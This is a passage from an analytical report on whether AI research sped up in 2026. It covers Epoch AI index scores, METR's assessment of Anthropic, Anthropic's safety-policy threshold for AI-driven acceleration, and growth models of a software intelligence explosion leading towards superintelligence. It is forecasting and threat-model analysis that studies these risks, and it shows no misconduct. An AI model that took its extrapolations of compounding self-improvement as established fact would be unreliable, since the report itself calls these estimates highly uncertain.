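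Epoch AI anchors its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The steady rise of 14 points a year in the best score began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models that don't do this improved by only 6 points a year.

In November 2026, the best score rose well above the old trend, which would have reached about 168 by 9 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the old trend's rate of 14 points a year, the new record came about five months early. The margin of error for recent record holders is about three points either way, so a single score six points above the trend could be partly a fluke. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly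 tied the record about a week later, which makes a fluke less likely.

One rough way to check for a change of pace is to compare the best models of spring 2024, autumn 2025 and November 2026:

| Best model from | Points a year until autumn 2025 | Points a year since | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 24.4 | 1.9x |
| OpenAI | 15.2 | 21.3 | 1.4x |
| Any developer | 14.8 | 21.8 | 1.5x |

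Each row uses only three models, so the ratios depend heavily on which ones are chosen. OpenAI's row uses GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra. Starting in September 2024 with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, would raise OpenAI's ratio to 1.7x, because the first period would no longer include the large gain that came with reasoning. Keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the starting point but ending the first period in December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro, would lower the ratio to 1.2x. OpenAI's models have probably improved faster since autumn 2025, but much less than twice as fast.

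Comparing each company with its own past makes sense because a change in the mix of companies can look like acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

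The timing of OpenAI's improvement is evidence against agents having caused it. OpenAI's best score rose at 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, and at about 22 points a year from then until November. Until June, its agents ran for fewer hours than its people worked, and their use then multiplied. If agents were causing the improvement, the rate should have risen more in the second period.

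This evidence is limited for two reasons. Training a model takes months, so much of the agents' autumn work can't have affected a model released in November. The scores are also imprecise. If April's score was three points too high, the pace actually rose from about 16 points a year to about 27.

### The speedup of 2024

Progress has sped up before, at a time when AI could do very little research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The time horizons that METR measures began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with AI companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

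Epoch AI also tested whether the 2024 speedup was real by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

So one good idea about training can nearly double the pace of progress without any help from agents. Another speedup of similar size could have a similar cause. To attribute it to AI, someone has to examine a company's research from the inside and rule out the other explanations.

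### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

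METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR's figures for those models therefore come from Anthropic's records.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

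When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR says the difference may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

The public scores show a similar difference, with 1.9x for Anthropic and 1.5x for any developer. They also suggest a third explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. Its best model in autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's, and by November 2026 the two companies were level. Closing that gap accounts for about a quarter of the increase in Anthropic's pace. Catching up is usually easier than leading, since a company can learn from what has worked for its rivals.

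### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80% of it, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The share makes it possible to estimate the AI-attributable acceleration. A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

AI would therefore have made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

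| Pace of progress | Half due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.45x | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| 2.8x (top of the interval) | 1.9x | 2.4x | 2.8x |

Even a precise figure for AI's share of the speedup would be somewhat arbitrary, because the causes multiply each other's effects. If hiring alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast and AI alone 1.6 times, together they would make it 1.92 times as fast. AI's share of the gain would then be 78% if measured by taking the AI away, but 65% if measured by adding AI to the old workforce.

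According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, doesn't account for the acceleration. This result is important because Pachocki and many others see computing power as the main driver of progress.

Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong comment, notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. Another quoted researcher favoured a different cause, unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

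Claude Mythos Preview was the model behind Anthropic's largest jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

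This account is compatible with METR's 80%, because that figure describes the acceleration in autumn 2026. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose steeply between February and August, so AI's contribution could well have grown a lot between late 2025 and autumn 2026. If it did, the calculation above combines an average pace since October 2025 with a share that applies only to the end of that period. The 1.7x is more plausible as an estimate for autumn 2026 than for the whole year.

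An AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x is still high compared with the estimates of how much faster AI makes researchers. Since chips limit experiments, progress speeds up by less than the researchers do, so AI would have to make them considerably more than 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate for AI research labour is only 1.7x, and the trade that OpenAI's researchers would accept implies about the same for their teams.

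Either Anthropic's researchers gain more than these estimates suggest, or METR's 80% is too high. AI could also improve models in ways that don't save anyone's time, for example by producing training tasks that nobody would have written by hand. A figure between 1.3x and 1.7x seems to fit the rest of the evidence better, though METR saw a lot of data that might justify a higher one.

### What Anthropic redacted

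Outsiders can't check the most informative part of that data because Anthropic redacted most of it, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Mowshowitz thinks the report contains only the part of the argument that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. One researcher also favoured a redacted cause that would have weakened the case for AI, so the hidden evidence may not all support the same conclusion.

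The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is important for judging whether the speedup will compound, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind it.

Anthropic had reasons to care how the result looked. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the assessment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down. Evidence of fast progress might attract investors and would support Amodei's argument. These incentives are a reason to want more of the evidence in public, though not a reason to think that Anthropic gave METR false data.

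### A jump or a steeper slope?

If Anthropic found one very good way to train Mythos Preview, its models' scores would jump once and then keep rising at the old pace. A straight line drawn through the whole period would still come out steeper. A forecast that extended that line would predict too much progress, because it would treat a one-time gain as a faster yearly pace.

Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from public models alone that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change, though he was always sceptical of this. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding those scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x.

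dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, with help from Claude, and found that a mixture of the two explanations fits well. In one version, scores jump with Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. In another, which allows ten weeks for the new model to affect research, the later slope is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay's best guess is that the pace has reached about 2x only recently and was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026.

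Mixing public and internal models could also cause error. If METR had dated older models by their release and newer ones by their first use inside Anthropic, the newer ones would appear too early, and progress would look faster than it was. Brinsa's description suggests that METR avoided this by using the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. But a company doesn't finish or keep every model it tries, so the internal models may still be an unusual sample.

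This objection has weakened since METR published its assessment on 5 November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out four days later, and with it included, Anthropic's public models alone show a 1.9x acceleration on Epoch AI's index. That calculation uses different benchmarks and no secret data, but it includes only three models, too few to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope.

### The baseline and the scale

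The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Anthropic's best public score rose 15.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Over the next seven months, it rose at a rate of less than 9 points a year. METR's baseline includes both the fast year and most of the slower seven months. Anthropic's pace since autumn 2025 is only 1.6 times its pace in the fast year.

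Either baseline is defensible. A longer period is less sensitive to when particular models come out, and the slow stretch may just reflect that timing. But a baseline period that ends with a slow stretch makes later progress look more impressive.

The scale could also mislead, because the spacing of ECI scores depends on the statistical method that combines the benchmarks. A rise from 165 to 170 may not represent as much progress as a rise from 135 to 140. If the newest benchmarks spread the top models further apart, every company will seem to have sped up. dprkay worries about the opposite error, that progress could look like a straight line whatever its real pace, because benchmark developers respond to new models and companies respond to new benchmarks.

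METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a clear answer. Many research tasks aren't like this, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models did worse on those that need judgment. If companies have become better mainly at training models on tasks that a program can grade, benchmark scores could rise twice as fast while usefulness in research rises more slowly.

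OpenAI's success rates on real tasks offer a rough check on whether benchmarks exaggerate the speedup. About five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. OpenAI's ECI pace until autumn 2025 therefore implies a doubling about every 120 days, and its pace since then implies one every 86 days. On real research tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 95 to 150 days between March and October 2026. That range fits the old pace better, as one would expect if benchmarks exaggerate the speedup. But the estimate comes from two months of data, so it is only a weak reason to doubt the speedup.

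### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled also matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling that plausibly comes from AI as a threshold.

Anthropic's assessments of this risk have changed quickly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, objecting in part that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

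By August, Anthropic was estimating the acceleration directly. It wrote in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa points out that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

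The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. But a threshold turns that difference into a yes or a no, and the company that has to act on the answer also makes the estimate. It would be better to publish the range and the probability that the true value is above the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR, concludes from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Naam, Anthropic says it will reach the doubling soon, and he thinks it is irresponsible for a company in that position to withhold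 the most compelling evidence.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the line depends partly on how one reads the condition about AI. METR's estimates of about a 2x speedup, with 80% of the increase due to AI, are enough if total progress has to double with AI as the main cause, but not if AI alone has to double the pace, because its share amounts to a 1.8x speedup. The answer also depends on the baseline, which the policy defines as the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fast year from February 2024 counts as sustained, its speedup is 1.6x based on the public scores, which is below the threshold on either reading.

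### What the evidence implies about OpenAI

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so its numbers don't transfer directly to OpenAI. On the public index, OpenAI's pace has risen by about 1.4x. If AI were responsible for 80% of that increase, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it would have sped up OpenAI's progress by about 1.3x. The 80% is the weakest part of this estimate, because METR based it on Anthropic's data about compute, hiring and AI use.

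Computing power could easily account for more of the speedup at OpenAI than agents do. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its compute had grown significantly since 2025. If much of that growth went into larger training runs, its models would have improved faster even if none of its researchers had used an agent. OpenAI's pace had also risen by April 2026, before agents ran for as many hours as people worked.

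On the other hand, OpenAI's researchers have agents about as capable as Anthropic's and use them heavily. It would be surprising if agents greatly accelerated research at one company and did almost nothing at the other. OpenAI may be some months behind in putting them to work, in which case the effect should appear in the models it releases in 2027. The public index could also understate OpenAI's recent progress, because it includes only released models. At 21 points a year, holding a model back for three months would hide about five points.

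OpenAI could settle much of this with its own index. If it dated each model by when its researchers could first use it, and published the compute used to train each one, outsiders could check whether progress sped up after agents became common and whether larger training runs explain any increase. OpenAI has said that companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and publishing these two series would be a good start.

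## Could software improvements alone sustain the acceleration?

Software improvements alone might sustain the acceleration, but the evidence is too imprecise to say. Forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion if AI progress keeps speeding up through better algorithms on a fixed supply of chips. Whether this can happen depends on a number that most published estimates place close to the threshold, and those estimates largely ignore the chips needed for experiments. If such an explosion is possible, the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the first of several. Otherwise, progress might settle at a faster pace or gradually slow down again.

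### From Good's argument to a growth model

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965, in a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design an even better one, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

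Good's argument leaves out how much work each new machine takes. If a machine is twice as good but the next improvement is four times as hard, each generation takes longer than the last. Other technologies also help to improve themselves. Better computer chips power better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. Yet the chip industry has needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

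Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought turned the argument into a growth model that allows for this. They adapted an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. AI companies have already used up some easy ideas, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

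Once AI does all the research, labour no longer depends on hiring. It equals the number of chips, C, times the research that each chip can do, which is A. Replacing L with C × A gives:

yearly gain in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even with a fixed number of chips.

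The **returns parameter**, r, is λ divided by β. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the problem). The threshold is r = 1.

### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice in that time, so the same chips end up doing four times as much research per month. The next doubling requires twice as much research, which takes 6 months at four times the speed. The doublings after that take 3 months and then 6 weeks.

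If r is 0.5, the first doubling of research makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient. The next doubling requires twice the work at 1.4 times the speed, so it takes 17 months, and the two after that take 24 and 34 months. Each doubling takes longer because the problems get harder faster than the AIs improve.

Most estimates are closer to 1 than these examples, and there the difference takes years to become obvious:

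| Doubling of cumulative research | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth | 18.2 months | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Total gain in efficiency | 16x in 6.7 years | 32x in 5 years | 64x in 3.9 years |

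If r is below 1, the speedup wouldn't sustain itself, but software could still improve substantially. At r = 0.8, it becomes 16 times as efficient in less than seven years with no additional chips. Full automation could also produce a large one-time speedup at any value of r, because a company would suddenly have far more research labour.

At r = 1.2, the intervals shrink so fast that they add up to less than eight years, however many there are. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely efficient within eight years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that this wouldn't happen because the AI has to improve the software in separate steps, such as designing and training a successor, and each step takes some minimum time. Growth could still be much faster than exponential for a while. Once the steps could get no shorter, it would probably become exponential,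 though still very fast, and later flatten out as the software approached its limits.

### What are the estimates of r worth?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the first at about 2.5x a year and the second, based on staff numbers at AI companies, at about 2.4x. Dividing the logarithms gives an r of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

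| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |

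Only one of these ranges is entirely above 1, and none is entirely below it. Half of the rows come from chess or computer vision, where progress may have little to do with progress in training agents.

The estimates of research input are crude. A company's headcount includes people who do no research, and counting only people leaves out the chips used for experiments, which have also multiplied. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and chips both triple each year. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, that assumption alone would lower r from 1.07 to 0.83.

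The division also assumes that efficiency has grown at a steady rate. This was roughly true while people did nearly all the research, but it would stop being true as soon as AI started to accelerate progress, which is when the answer matters most.

Estimates of efficiency gains differ even more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. They also cite estimates ranging from 1.5x a year for small models to 10x a year for all software improvements combined. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about 6x a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

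| Efficiency gain per year | r if research input grows 2.4x a year | r if it grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5x | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3x | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6x | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10x | 2.7 | 2.1 |

A statement from Anthropic supports the higher rows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimated a model's training compute must have underestimated how efficiently Anthropic used it.

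But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because companies use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of its models. A better algorithm may therefore need few chips for the final run but still have taken many to discover.

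### Is efficiency enough?

The simple model also treats quantity and quality of research as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model therefore requires AI both to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to learn the remaining tasks quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

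For the second condition, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. That gives returns of 3.45 for learning new tasks, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns have to exceed 1, and they did in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

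The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so, as he says, it isn't the probability of an explosion. A more useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all his other inputs would remove only 24%.

He may be too optimistic about how fast AI learns new tasks. His calculation uses METR's doubling time of 131 days, and the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew about that fast in 2026. But at the much slower growth rate of the 80% horizon, the returns would be about 0.6 instead of 3.45, and people would remain the bottleneck. The 80% figures are too fragile to justify rejecting his model, but they are a reason to measure reliability better.

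### What if experiments need more chips?

The main objection to a software explosion is that agents can't replace the chips that experiments need. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out because it includes only the chips that run the agents. The researcher with the data filter could have a thousand agents thinking of better filters, but she would still have to train models to find out which filters work.

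How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is 0, a project needs them in fixed proportions, just as a taxi needs one driver. Above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips. If labour and compute start out equally important, a standard formula for the amount of research is:

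research = [½ L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. With the same number of chips, extra labour then has these effects:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x |

Adding agents could at most double the pace of research if σ is 0.5, but could increase it without limit if σ is 2.

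Economists' estimates of σ for AI companies depend on what kind of experiments matter. In the main model of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), labour and compute are strong substitutes. In a second model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to 0. The data on research compute and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

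The median answers to OpenAI's November survey suggest that losing 40% of a team's staff is as bad as losing 30% of its chips. If so, and if σ is 1, labour accounts for about 41% of research and compute for 59%. The survey doesn't show whether σ is 1, but it suggests that researchers consider chips at least as important as colleagues.

A fixed supply of chips for experiments would raise the threshold for r considerably. If labour accounts for half of research, doubling AI labour increases research by only 1.4x, so r would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. If labour accounts for 41%, r would have to exceed 2.4. With research input growing 3x a year, r reaches 2 only if efficiency improves about 9x a year, near the top of the published estimates.

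One good reply to this objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method lets a small model learn the same amount with half the chips, the researcher can run two comparisons instead of one, and the threshold moves back towards 1. This doesn't help much if she always has to test her ideas on the largest models, because those keep growing.

Good research judgment can also replace some computing power. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert. The problems were small, but the result is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.

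Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress recently sped up without faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI caused most of the speedup. Davidson thinks this is further evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But it doesn't test the more moderate view he finds more plausible, that compute would cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

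Davidson also worries about algorithms that only work, or that people only discover, at a new scale. Pachocki thinks most new algorithms are of this kind. If he is right, much of what looks like software progress depends on more chips, and it would slow down if the supply stopped growing. No estimate of r based on past data can rule this out, because companies' computing power grew throughout the period the data cover.

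A shortage of chips would probably weaken the loop a lot but not stop it. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has stayed nearly flat, which fits that view.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith summarises the main reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026): OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should bring a smaller speedup than the last, and faster progress would take exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated, though he still expects it to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology.

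The last point is out of date. METR's assessment of Anthropic and the record scores of November 2026 came after he wrote, and both suggest that progress has sped up. Diminishing returns are a stronger argument. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion. They found that progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it had become more expensive and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

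Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on a model from the Elasticity Institute, where all of Cunningham's co-authors work. Their paper helps show where a shortfall like Naam's could come from. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume an r of 1, so each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. For doublings to keep coming at the same pace, those 4.5 points have to double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

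Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration, but it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, not 5 to 10 times. They also think the loop has been getting stronger.

The 9% comes from reported uplift, so the result depends on whose reports one believes. Suppose all of the uplift arrived over the latest 20 points of the index, slightly less than a year's progress at the recent pace:

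| Current uplift | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x (Greenblatt) | 2.7% | 5.8 times |
| 4x (Anthropic staff, March 2026) | 6.9% | 2.2 times |
| 10x (Cotra) | 11.5% | 1.3 times |

A modest uplift is therefore enough to produce a shortfall as large as Naam's. The table treats labour as the only input to research. If chips matter equally, the gains per point are half as large and the loop has to strengthen by twice as much. A higher r would help. At r = 1.5, a 10x uplift would cross the threshold if chips didn't matter.

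### Cotra's case for superintelligence within a year

The 10x in the last row comes from Cotra's response to METR's report on 6 November. She works backwards from the doubled pace at Anthropic. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.

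She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. With this adjustment, she estimates that the uplift needed is about 10x, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12x from internal models.

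The result depends heavily on how much of the speedup AI caused. If AI had sped up progress by only 1.7x, the same method would give an uplift of 4x to 6x before the allowance for harder ideas. At 1.3x, it would give 2.1x to 2.6x, not far above the estimate for OpenAI's researchers. Kaplan's statement also lowers the figure somewhat, because algorithms don't have to speed up as much if they were already responsible for most of the progress.

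Her most dramatic conclusion is that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in 12 months, twice the old pace. To simplify, suppose this doubles the pace again, and so does every further two years' worth. The next two years' worth then takes 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and the one after that 6 weeks. However many of these steps there are, together they take less than another 12 months.

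This doesn't require an unusually high r. Two years of progress at the old pace is about 28 points on the ECI, or six doublings of efficiency. In the earlier table, at r = 1.2, the intervals also halve after about six doublings. But that table assumes that AI does all the research and never runs short of chips for experiments. The last steps would also require each new generation of models to be designed, trained and tested in only weeks, which is unlikely.

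If the doubling happened only once, Anthropic would keep making two years' worth of progress every year. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks even this could lead to AI that surpasses people in every field as early as 2028 or 2029. Linch sees no strong reason for the speedup to stop at 2x and suggests 4x and then 8x could follow.

Naam and Cotra agree that AI already helps with AI research and that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about how much each further gain in capability will add to research productivity. Naam thinks OpenAI's data show small productivity gains, and he assumes they will stay small. The naive extrapolation depends on the gains already being large and staying large enough to more than offset the growing difficulty. Cotra herself described the sceptical alternative in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), in which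 automation may be necessary just to keep progress at its old pace.

The gains might well grow as agents take over more of the work, because people would then delay less of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects such a change to be sudden. Smith quotes him as arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI quickly overtook the best people because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This argument is stronger for speeding up a training program than for choosing a research direction, where feedback is slow.

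There are also reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the software until the rest becomes the bottleneck. If two parts of a training process use equal amounts of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute that one of them needs, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the part that AI hasn't learned to improve.

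Davidson's position between the two seems the most reasonable. He thinks Anthropic's results show that more capable models add much more research labour than he had expected, but he has changed his mind only slightly about how much that labour can achieve without extra compute. He now considers an explosion more likely, but says either outcome is still possible.

### What faster progress at fixed compute would look like

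The sign of a software explosion would be each doubling of efficiency arriving sooner than the last, with the same chips and staff. A rising ECI score isn't enough to show this, because a company can also raise its score by training larger models.

None of OpenAI's published figures measures software efficiency, and the company collected them while its computing power was growing significantly. Even the growth in agent use is partly a result of having more chips to run agents on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If OpenAI's models now improve faster, these figures can't show how much of the gain comes from better software and how much from more computing power.

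OpenAI could test this while continuing to buy chips. Every few months, it could train a model to the same test score and record how much compute this took. It would also have to publish how fast its research inputs grew. Suppose efficiency improved by 3x in one year and by 5x in the next. If staff and research compute tripled in both years, r rose from 1 to about 1.5, which would be evidence that the loop could sustain itself. If they grew fivefold in the second year, r stayed at 1, and the faster growth in inputs would explain the faster progress.

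The company should do this with both small and large models, since efficiency seems to improve at different rates at different scales. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also recommends that companies report how long each turn of the loop takes, especially in training. It warns that returns measured over a short period may change later, so they can't prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out. A few years of such data would still narrow the estimates of r considerably. Even the best current estimates rely on guesses about how much compute companies use.

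## Is 2026 ahead of the AI 2027 scenario or behind it?

AI in 2026 is somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario on most measures, but may be ahead on the one most relevant to this report, how much AI speeds up AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, thought this speedup was well behind schedule. In November it put the speedup five months ahead, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

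*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research and build superintelligence by December 2027. OpenBrain stands for whichever company is in the lead, and its rivals are three to nine months behind.

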